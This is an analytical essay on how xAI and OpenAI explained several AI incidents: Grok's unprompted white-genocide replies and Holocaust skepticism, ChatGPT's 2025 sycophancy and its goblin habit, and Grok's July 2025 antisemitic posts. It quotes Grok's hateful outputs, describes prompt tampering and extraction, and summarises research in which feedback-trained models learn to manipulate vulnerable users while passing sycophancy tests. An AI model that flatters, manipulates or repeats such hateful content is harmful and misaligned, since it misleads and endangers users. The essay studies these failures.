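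The altered instructions also explain why Grok kept returning to one subject. The users had nothing in common except that they were talking to Grok, so the cause had to be something present in all their conversations. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok while the fault was still occurring. She posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about white genocide, Newsday (2025) reported. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers usually vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

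Grok's wording differed from reply to reply, and it often answered the real question first, so "hard-coded" is a little too strong if it means a fixed text. Grok also tended to dispute the claim of white genocide after introducing it, calling it debated and citing the court ruling against it. If xAI had retrained the model to treat the claim as true, Grok would probably have asserted it more plainly. The hedging looks more like the result of a new instruction given to a model whose training had not changed, although the instruction might also have asked for hedging.

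A chatbot's fixation on one subject doesn't by itself prove that someone edited its prompt. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything. Anthropic made it by finding and amplifying the model's internal representation of the bridge, without giving it any instruction. Platformer compared Grok with Golden Gate Claude to show how much more work this method takes than editing a prompt.

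The clearest difference between the two cases is that some of Grok's replies mentioned being instructed. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) reports that a user in a thread about a congressional hearing asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Grok gave an equivocal answer and then wrote, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". A chatbot's statements about its own instructions are generally poor evidence, but here the user hadn't suggested the idea, because nobody had asked about instructions.

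Grok gave its longer explanations when people asked about the fault. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, got Grok to produce what it presented as the exact prompt, which told it to reflect the white-genocide narrative "even if the query is unrelated." Tufekci warned that Grok could have invented this. Landymore noted in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that in one such conversation Grok cited users' posts and news reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. By then, Grok could have assembled its explanation from the coverage.

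Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought the instruction was real but was not in Grok's own system prompt. Some replies referred to a "Post Analysis", and he guessed that this came from a second, hidden model that searched X and the web and passed its findings to Grok. If someone had given the instruction to that model, Grok's own prompt would have contained nothing unusual. xAI's statement suggests the instruction was in Grok's prompt, since it mentions the response bot's prompt. Either way the cause was configuration, but publishing Grok's system prompt would reveal the instruction only if it was there.

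*Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, by Foulds, Feldman and Pan, reports that independent researchers got similar responses by adding text before their prompts. The text told the model to treat the claims of white genocide as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song that Grok kept mentioning. This shows that an instruction of that kind is enough to produce such replies, but not what the real instruction contained. The article doesn't report how often the added text worked.

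The instruction's actual wording matters for judging intent. The researchers' text, as quoted, doesn't tell Grok to raise the subject everywhere. Golbeck also suspected that this was a mistake, and that whoever made the change had wanted a particular answer to questions about South Africa but ended up with one that "was coming up a lot more often" than planned. xAI's phrase about a specific response on a political topic would fit that explanation. If Tufekci's version is accurate, Grok was instructed to bring up the subject in unrelated conversations.

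### The answer about the Holocaust

On May 15, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed the figure of about six million to "mainstream sources" and said it was skeptical "without primary evidence, as numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. The historical evidence for the figure is overwhelming.

The next day another user asked Grok why it had been skeptical. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quoted the reply, which blamed the unauthorized change of May 14 for making Grok "question mainstream narratives". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, attributed this explanation to xAI. But The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the change and the Holocaust answer were connected, and the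 explanation that Mediaite and The Independent (2025) quoted came from Grok. xAI had posted its statement the night before Grok's reply, so Grok could have been repeating the news. Grok was also inconsistent, calling its Holocaust answer "nuanced, not skeptical" in another reply that Futurism quoted.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. The South African replies had stopped on Wednesday, and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. xAI said it had restored the earlier prompt but didn't give the hour, so part of the change may still have been in effect on Thursday. Even then, the company had described an instruction about one political topic, and an instruction to discuss South African farmers wouldn't obviously make a model cast doubt on the history of the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that it might if the altered prompt had also told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives, which it reportedly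 did, but the wording Tufekci obtained includes no such line.

Newsday found that the instructions xAI had on public display on GitHub that Thursday included one telling Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". This closely matches Grok's Holocaust answer, which also used the word "mainstream". If that line caused the answer, the cause was still configuration, but xAI had approved it and was now showing it to the public as a sign of good faith.

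The line in Grok's published prompt telling it to be skeptical explains its Holocaust answer at least as well as the unauthorized change does, and this explanation doesn't depend on anything Grok wrote about itself. But one answer to one user isn't enough to establish the cause. By May 21, The Decoder found Grok relying on mainstream academic sources about the Holocaust, which counts somewhat against this explanation if xAI had left the line in place. A better test would put the question to the same model a few hundred times under the published prompt, then again with the line removed. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

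### What "unauthorized" leaves out

"Unauthorized" describes whether someone had permission to change Grok's prompt, and Grok would have given the same replies if the change had been approved.

xAI never named the person responsible in its statement or said what the motive was. Many people suspected Musk, because the replies echoed his views and he kept posting about South Africa that week. That is a reason for suspicion but says nothing about who typed the instruction, and an employee hoping to please him would have left the same traces. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, contrasted his silence with Google's explanation and apology over Gemini. Musk had not directly acknowledged Grok's replies when she wrote.

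The failure of review is arguably the more important gap. TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company didn't say how. The process might have relied on employees choosing to follow it, or someone with special access might have switched it off, and these problems need different repairs. The edit triggered the incident, but it was possible because one person could change the live prompt alone. Babuschkin had described much the same weakness in February, so xAI had nearly three months to fix it. Users also noticed both faults before the company acknowledged them, so the monitoring team it promised is sensible but late.

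Outsiders could check very little of xAI's explanation of the May incident. They saw when the replies began and ended, but X deleted many of the replies, and the altered prompt never became public. The current prompt on GitHub doesn't show what the prompt contained on May 14, whether the live system uses the same text, or whether xAI also used a hidden second model or a round of fine-tuning.

Publishing the prompts was still useful. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, could show several revisions of the prompt for Grok's X bot within a single week, including one with a line telling it not to take its answers from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Outsiders could also examine the published text in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler.

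*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a way to detect a changed prompt without seeing it. A tester asks a chatbot the same questions repeatedly, converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and averages them. The tester later repeats this and compares the averages. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the tester shuffles the old and new answers together many times and counts how often a random split produces as large a difference. In a trial with Grok 4 and a real system prompt, the method flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't.

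The South African replies were obvious without statistics. The statistical method would be more useful for detecting a less obvious shift, like the one in April, if someone had collected answers beforehand. It would show that the answers had changed, but not whether retraining or a new prompt had caused the change.

A later case shows why such checks are still necessary. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found that in October 2025, Grok 4's website gave the same piece of ethnonationalist pseudoscience scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2, where higher scores meant more approval. Two weeks later, the scores were all between 70 and 75. The average through the API was 24.8 both times, which suggests that xAI had changed the website's setup, not the model. Musk reposted a message that cited xAI insiders about an update to the system prompts, but the study found no official record of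 the update.

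## ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 and its goblins in 2026

About three weeks before Grok began bringing up South Africa, ChatGPT began praising almost anything its users wrote. A year later, OpenAI explained why its newest models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI blamed both behaviors on its own training, specifically on a reward signal in each case. The flattery was the more serious fault, but OpenAI had much better evidence for its explanation of the goblins.

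### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of uncritical praise, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the chatbot even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment.

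By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, April 28. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The first explanation from inside the company was configuration. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found a fix. Willison asked whether anyone had captured the prompts from before and after the fix, and a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets models to break their rules) had done so. The old prompt instructed ChatGPT to try to "match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid flattery.

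OpenAI later confirmed that the line telling ChatGPT to match the user's mood had not caused the flattery. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer, so it could not by itself explain a sudden change in late April. The comparison had seemed to identify the cause because a chatbot told to match the user's mood might well praise a user who was excited about a bad idea.

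The line could still have contributed if the new weights made the model follow it more closely than before. The prompt fix doesn't show whether it did, because OpenAI removed the line and added a warning against flattery at the same time.

### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI published its first official explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on April 29. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as a normal part of its training. OpenAI did not say in the post what it had done differently in April or whether it had tested the result. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

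In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models with several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

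OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 10 points and a flattering answer 6, while the thumbs reward gives the candid answer 3 and the flattering one 9. If the thumbs reward counts for 30% of the total, the candid answer scores 7.9 and the flattering one 6.9. If it counts for 50%, the candid answer scores 6.5 and the flattering one 7.5. A team could therefore test the new reward at 30%, find nothing wrong, and then make a second change that reduced the weight of the primary reward enough for the flattering answer to score higher.

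OpenAI also said that before the launch, the model had generally done well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its launch checks did not test for it. It trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

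The A/B tests were a poor check for flattery because they partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then score better on a test that uses the same ratings. OpenAI should therefore have expected a good result whether the update had made ChatGPT more useful or only more flattering.

### What OpenAI established about the flattery

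The rollback is good evidence that the April update caused the problem. Lambert (2025) noted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI had released new weights and not just a new prompt. The flattery appeared with those weights, and OpenAI reported more balanced behavior after removing them, as expected if training was the cause. The evidence has a small gap because OpenAI didn't say which system prompt the restored model used.

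The evidence about which part of the update was responsible is much weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor" agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. People have often repeated this hypothesis as a finding.

To test whether the thumbs reward contributed to the flattery, OpenAI could have retrained the model without that reward and measured how much less it flattered people. Testing every combination of three changes would have required eight models, and the update contained more than three changes. OpenAI wrote that the changes had looked beneficial individually, which suggests that it already had some of these models. But its launch checks didn't measure sycophancy, so those results are little evidence of whether any single change had made the model more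 flattering.

Lambert, who researches this kind of training, inferred some of the details. He thought OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and that ChatGPT's training had then exploited that model too easily. He wrote that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always" pursue the simplest one. That is too strong as a general rule, but a reward for pleasing the user could well be easier to earn than one for being right.

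Some respected people in Lambert's field suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because users complained. Lambert disagreed, partly because people who train model behavior at several companies had told him they weren't concerned with keeping users engaged. Outsiders can't check those conversations. OpenAI's own account puts the cause somewhere between malice and accident, since the company didn't intend to make ChatGPT flattering but released the flattering version because users liked it.

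### Whether ratings teach flattery

Earlier research supported OpenAI's hypothesis. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the human preference data that developers use for training and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It concluded that these preferences likely contributed to sycophancy.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback more directly. They had a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk with simulated users who rated its answers, trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and repeated the process. The model eventually told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that "a small hit" before an important review was a great idea.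 Even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to identify those users and behaved normally with everyone else.

This experiment could also explain why OpenAI's evaluations looked fine. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy, so even a company that ran such tests might have missed the problem. But Williams and colleagues trained their models on simulated ratings, whereas OpenAI used real ones alongside other rewards meant to keep the model honest. The experiment therefore shows that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a model manipulative, but not how much those ratings contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

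More recent work complicates the idea that people simply prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded answers in three collections of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Agreement was also often appropriate, because the user was right.

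The exceptions are more worrying for OpenAI's method. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions. It was -2.3 points in Community Alignment, which uses recruited annotators in five countries. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more like the Chatbot Arena votes, since they too come from the person who asked. This fits a remark by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, quoted by Lambert, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

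A weak preference can also have a large effect if training optimizes for it strongly enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed this mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their model, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Agreement with false beliefs becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(βr) among the original model's answers.

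Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all corrections earn the same lower reward. If rewards are learned from comparisons in the usual way, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β.

| Strength of training (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
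|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. If they had chosen the correction 55% of the time, stronger training would have made the model more honest.

Memory is a second possible cause, and it is partly a matter of configuration because ChatGPT adds the stored facts to the conversation. OpenAI wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did find a broad effect when they tested 14 models. Placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Nobody knows how much ChatGPT's memory contributed in April, but this result makes it harder to treat the reward based on users' thumbs ratings as the only cause.

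### Where the goblins came from

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers asked colleagues investigating its verbal habits to include them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

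A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions as before, but that could still be very few, and OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rate. The company wasn't especially alarmed at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI looked again.

This time the staff found the goblins concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered, each with its own system prompt. The Nerdy prompt called for a playful, wise mentor who was enthusiastic about science and would undercut pretension "through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

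OpenAI didn't give total counts, but invented ones make the size of the difference clear. Imagine 100,000 responses containing 300 mentions of goblins.

| | Responses | Mentions | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 200 | 80 |
| Everything else | 97,500 | 100 | about 1 |

The rate is about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it, and this ratio would be the same for any total.

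Taken alone, that figure suggests a configuration cause. The same model mentioned goblins far more often when it received a particular prompt, which asked for playful language. OpenAI wrote that the prompt "partially explained" the habit. Some of the difference might also have come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask about fantasy games more often.

Retiring the personality would have seemed to confirm this. In the invented example, if the 2,500 Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, the total would have fallen from 300 to about 103. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If the investigation had ended there, the company could reasonably have blamed a badly written prompt.

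### Auditing the reward

OpenAI kept investigating because the habit had been growing from one model release to the next, which made staff suspect the personality training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help examine outputs from reinforcement learning. For the same task, they compared the scores of outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs that didn't.

One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out in the audit. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to outputs with creature words.

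An audit like this is valuable because it examines the suspected cause directly. With the flattery, OpenAI could only reason backward from a bad model to the changes that might have produced it. With the goblins, it could check the scores used in training and see that they favored outputs mentioning goblins. Comparing outputs from the same task also ruled out the possibility that goblins just came up more in tasks with generally high scores.

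The 76.2% figure shows how often the creature words had an advantage across datasets, but not how large the advantage was. OpenAI also didn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that would give 76.2% is 21, with an advantage in 16 of them. If each dataset were independent and equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would have an advantage only about 1.3% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation even with that few datasets.

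It is unclear whether the reward favored the word "goblin" or the style around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in high-scoring answers and scoring them again, but it didn't report doing this. The distinction is less important for explaining what caused the habit, because training makes the whole answer more likely, including any goblins in it.

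### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, so the audit didn't explain why goblins also appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. In the invented example, if the Nerdy rate doubled from 80 to 160 per 1,000 responses, the ordinary rate would rise from about 1 to about 2.

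This is the best reason to prefer a training cause, because a prompt can't affect a response that doesn't include it. The weights are the same in both conditions, so a habit that training strengthens in one can spread to the other. OpenAI also described a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, the company reused some outputs as examples for fine-tuning, and the model learned the habit from those examples as well. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

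OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

The parallel increase could also have come from something else in training that made the model more likely to mention goblins in general, since mentions would then have risen in both conditions too. The audit gives strong reason to suspect the Nerdy reward but doesn't rule out a second cause. OpenAI could have tested for one by training two versions of a model, one with the reward and one without it, much as Murray and colleagues did with the training data of Tülu 3. Instead, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time, and it published no mention rates for a model trained afterward.

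### What outsiders could tell

Most people learned about the goblins just before OpenAI explained them, when users found an instruction about them in the published system prompt for Codex. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the instruction prohibited mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. The instruction appeared twice. Barron Roth, who works at Google, posted logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 had used "goblin" several times in one day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was one of the reasons for the rule.

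Outsiders immediately proposed explanations, and *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected several of them. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of the people who rated answers had liked goblin imagery and that a quirk of training had exaggerated their taste. Another theory was that heavy training on programming had taught the model to talk about bugs as if they were curses.

The collection's author also ran some tests and came to the wrong conclusion. When asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it didn't mention goblins in ten conversations about fantasy and adventure. The author took these results as evidence that the habit was not a training artifact, and leaned toward thinking that coding personas sometimes brought it out.

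The tests were too small and used the wrong prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 5% of its answers, ten answers will contain none about 60% of the time. More importantly, the models tended to use creatures in metaphors, often in the middle of other work, and a model can do that without naming a goblin when someone asks for an animal. Arena, which lets people compare chatbots, had better evidence because it could count words across its ordinary traffic. Its plot showed the increase for GPT models, and Arena had no instruction against goblins that could have hidden it.

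A commenter later said Alexander was right. Training had rewarded the habit, as he claimed, but OpenAI never said that human raters were responsible. The Nerdy scores could have come from people or from another model.

### What remains unexplained

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward but did not establish where they first came from. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces occasionally, so GPT-5.1 or one of its predecessors must have mentioned goblins before the reward had much effect. OpenAI acknowledged that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. It's also unclear why the Nerdy reward gave the words high scores.

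Both questions have plausible answers. Programmers have long joked about gremlins and similar creatures in their machines, and a model trained on their writing would pick up some of those jokes. According to the Nerdy prompt, the world's strangeness "must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed", so a person or model judging answers by that description might well prefer one with a goblin in it. But OpenAI tested neither idea, and its explanation is complete only for the reward's effects.

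The instruction in Codex was not a lasting fix. OpenAI wrote that it had added the rule "to mitigate" the problem, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* called it a workaround. The rule did not change the model's weights, so it had no effect for people who used GPT-5.5 without it, as Arena's users did. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the rule, for users who want the model to mention the creatures again. The prompt change during the flattery incident was similar, except that OpenAI had an older model ready to replace the faulty one within a day.

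*the goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary published in May 2026, dismissed the fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it". That is a fair description of the rule in Codex, but it leaves out the changes to the reward and the training data, which could prevent the habit in later models. The commentary made a better point about detection, which was that OpenAI found the problem because it involved a single unusual noun that anyone could search for, and most side effects of a reward will be harder to spot. OpenAI presented the inquiry as a success for its auditing methods, though the goblins were unusually easy to find. The chance to claim such a success is one reason a company might want to admit a training fault.

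Flattery is harder to search for because no single word marks it, and whether praise is deserved depends on the conversation. Still, OpenAI could have done a similar audit in 2025. It could have taken pairs of answers to the same question, one candid and one flattering, and checked which the thumbs reward scored higher. Shapira and colleagues made this comparison with other reward models and found that agreement often received the higher score. Software could have done much of the sorting, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader, which judges whether agreement is appropriate, matched human labels about 92% of the time. OpenAI reported no such comparison in either of its accounts of the flattery.

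## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

After Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X in July 2025, xAI eventually said that the cause was a software update, not its language model. It said the update had accidentally restored some old instructions for 16 hours. OpenAI, by contrast, blamed its own training for ChatGPT's flattery and its references to goblins. xAI's explanation fits the worst posts fairly well, but Grok had begun repeating antisemitic claims at least a day before the 16 hours started, and the instructions xAI blamed seem too mild to have produced praise of Hitler by themselves.

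### From July 4 to July 9

Musk had been complaining about Grok for weeks. In June he accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it wrote that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. He planned to use the next Grok model to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train on. Czopek found that their suggestions included the claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

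On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He didn't say what the company had changed.

The next day, someone asked Grok to explain a post saying that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". Grok listed Hollywood's supposed faults, including anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. Fast Company (2025) dates this reply to Saturday. When another user asked whether a particular group was behind it, Grok named "Jewish executives". TechCrunch covered the exchange on Sunday, July 6, in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025). eWeek noted that a month earlier, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic.

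At about this time, xAI edited the system prompt it had been publishing since May, instructing Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* dates the edit to Sunday, July 6. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, dated it to Monday, July 7, in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Both could be right, because eWeek counted several updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

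Grok posted about Hitler on July 8. An account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok linked the surname to Jewish activists and repeated "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase. A user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When asked why, it recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a robotic Hitler in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

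Grok also posted vulgar insults about politicians in Turkey and Poland, and a Turkish court ordered a ban on it, according to *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Click2Houston.

At about 3 p.m. Pacific time on July 8, xAI switched off the bot on X. For a while it could answer only with images. The company deleted many of the posts and removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt. Late the next day, Musk launched Grok 4 in a livestream.

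### From "training" to an old instruction

The company issued its first official statement about an hour after the shutdown. Marcus quoted it in full in *Elon Musk's Grok AI echoes antisemitic tropes after latest 'politically incorrect' update*. The company said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like a filter on the bot's output. It added that it was "training only truth-seeking" and that users helped it find where "training could be improved". Taken at face value, the statement attributed at least part of the fault to training.

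On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Soon afterward he blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. A regression is a fault that a software update introduces into something that used to work. Musk's explanation had changed from a weakness in the model to a mistake in its configuration.

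xAI published its full account overnight on July 11 to 12, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) printed most of it. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific on July 7 it had updated "an upstream code path", software that prepares the text before it reaches the model. The update added a set of retired instructions to what Grok received, and they stayed there for 16 hours. The company described the cause as independent of the underlying language model.

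xAI said it had found the guilty lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behavior changes. Willison (2025) reproduced the three lines it blamed:

- An instruction to "tell it like it is" without worrying about offending "people who are politically correct".
- An instruction to work out a post's "tone, context and language" and match them in the reply.
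- An instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging answers over its values and to go along with any hatred already in a thread. Microsoft had similarly said that Bing Chat's model sometimes matched the tone of questions, but xAI had given Grok written instructions to do so.

Outsiders could not have found these lines in the prompt xAI published, because the update added them elsewhere in the software.

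Grok also gave several different explanations. On July 8 it blamed "an earlier model iteration". It told the journalist Jane Coaston that it had begun openly "calling out" such patterns with "my July 5 update". After xAI's apology, it blamed deprecated code. The second explanation fits the date of the Hollywood exchange, but Grok could have got the date from people discussing Musk's announcement, just as it probably got the last explanation from xAI.

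### What the sixteen hours cover

At least three changes could have influenced Grok that week, and they started at different times.

| Change | Reported dates | In effect for the Hollywood replies, July 5–6? | In effect for the Hitler posts, July 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The improvement Musk announced | From July 4 | Yes | Probably |
| The "politically incorrect" line | From July 6 or 7 until after the Hitler posts | Probably not | Yes |
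| The restored instructions | 11 p.m. on July 7 to about 3 p.m. on July 8 | No | Yes |

xAI's window ends when the bot went offline, as it should. Its beginning also fits the sharp turn for the worse. The Hollywood replies were antisemitic, but Grok attributed much of what it wrote to "critics" and "theories". By Tuesday it was recommending camps in its own voice. Something probably did change on Monday night.

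The restored instructions can't have caused the Hollywood replies, however, and xAI did not offer another explanation for them. It presented its account only as an explanation of what happened on July 8, but whatever had changed Grok's answers by July 5 may still have been affecting them three days later.

The "politically incorrect" line doesn't explain the earliest replies well either. Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* quotes a user who pointed out that the published prompt hadn't changed when Grok started warning against electing Democrats. The user suspected the system that finds sources for Grok, because the answers relied on the conservative Heritage Foundation. xAI could also have added the new line to the live bot before publishing it. The remaining possible cause is the July 4 improvement. xAI has said almost nothing about it, so it could have been new weights, new sources or a new prompt.

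The best evidence for a configuration cause is that the behavior seems to have been confined to X. Mowshowitz wrote that by all reports the private version of Grok had not behaved this way, and xAI said that no other service using its models was affected. If both versions ran on the same weights, the difference must have come from their configuration. But xAI didn't publish which weights each version used, and people trying to provoke Grok had more reason to do it in public, where others would see the result.

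The end of the incident is much weaker evidence of what caused it, because xAI took several steps within about a day, any one of which might have stopped the posts. It switched off the replies, deleted the restored instructions, removed the "politically incorrect" line and said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted it.

### Could three mild instructions do this?

None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the content of the July posts must have come from either the conversations or the model. In May, by contrast, Grok talked about South Africa after someone had given it an instruction on that subject.

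Some of the antisemitic content came from the conversations Grok was replying to. Grok apparently chose the name MechaHitler in response to a user who had offered it two antisemitic labels. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reported that Grok used "88", a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", without prompting, but in a thread where a user had already asked it for a joke about the Holocaust. Grok's replies also varied with the conversation. When a Jewish user asked, it said it opposed genocidal "solutions", and it still criticized Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service. A model instructed to reflect the tone of each thread would behave in roughly this way.

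Other posts fit xAI's explanation less well. Engadget found that Grok brought up Cindy Steinberg in posts where nobody had mentioned her. One restored instruction that xAI did not blame required Grok to mention any related news or backstory, which might explain some of these posts. But it doesn't explain why Grok answered a question about historical figures with Hitler, an answer the user was trying to elicit but had not supplied.

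Screenshots can also mislead here. Mowshowitz warned that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a reply that looks spontaneous may not be.

Any large language model has been trained on enough material about Nazism to write such posts. Whether it does depends on how firmly its training discourages them and on its instructions. The three lines in xAI's update may have triggered the posts, while weak training against hate speech made them possible. If so, it would be true that the update was independent of the model, but misleading to say that the model had no part in the posts.

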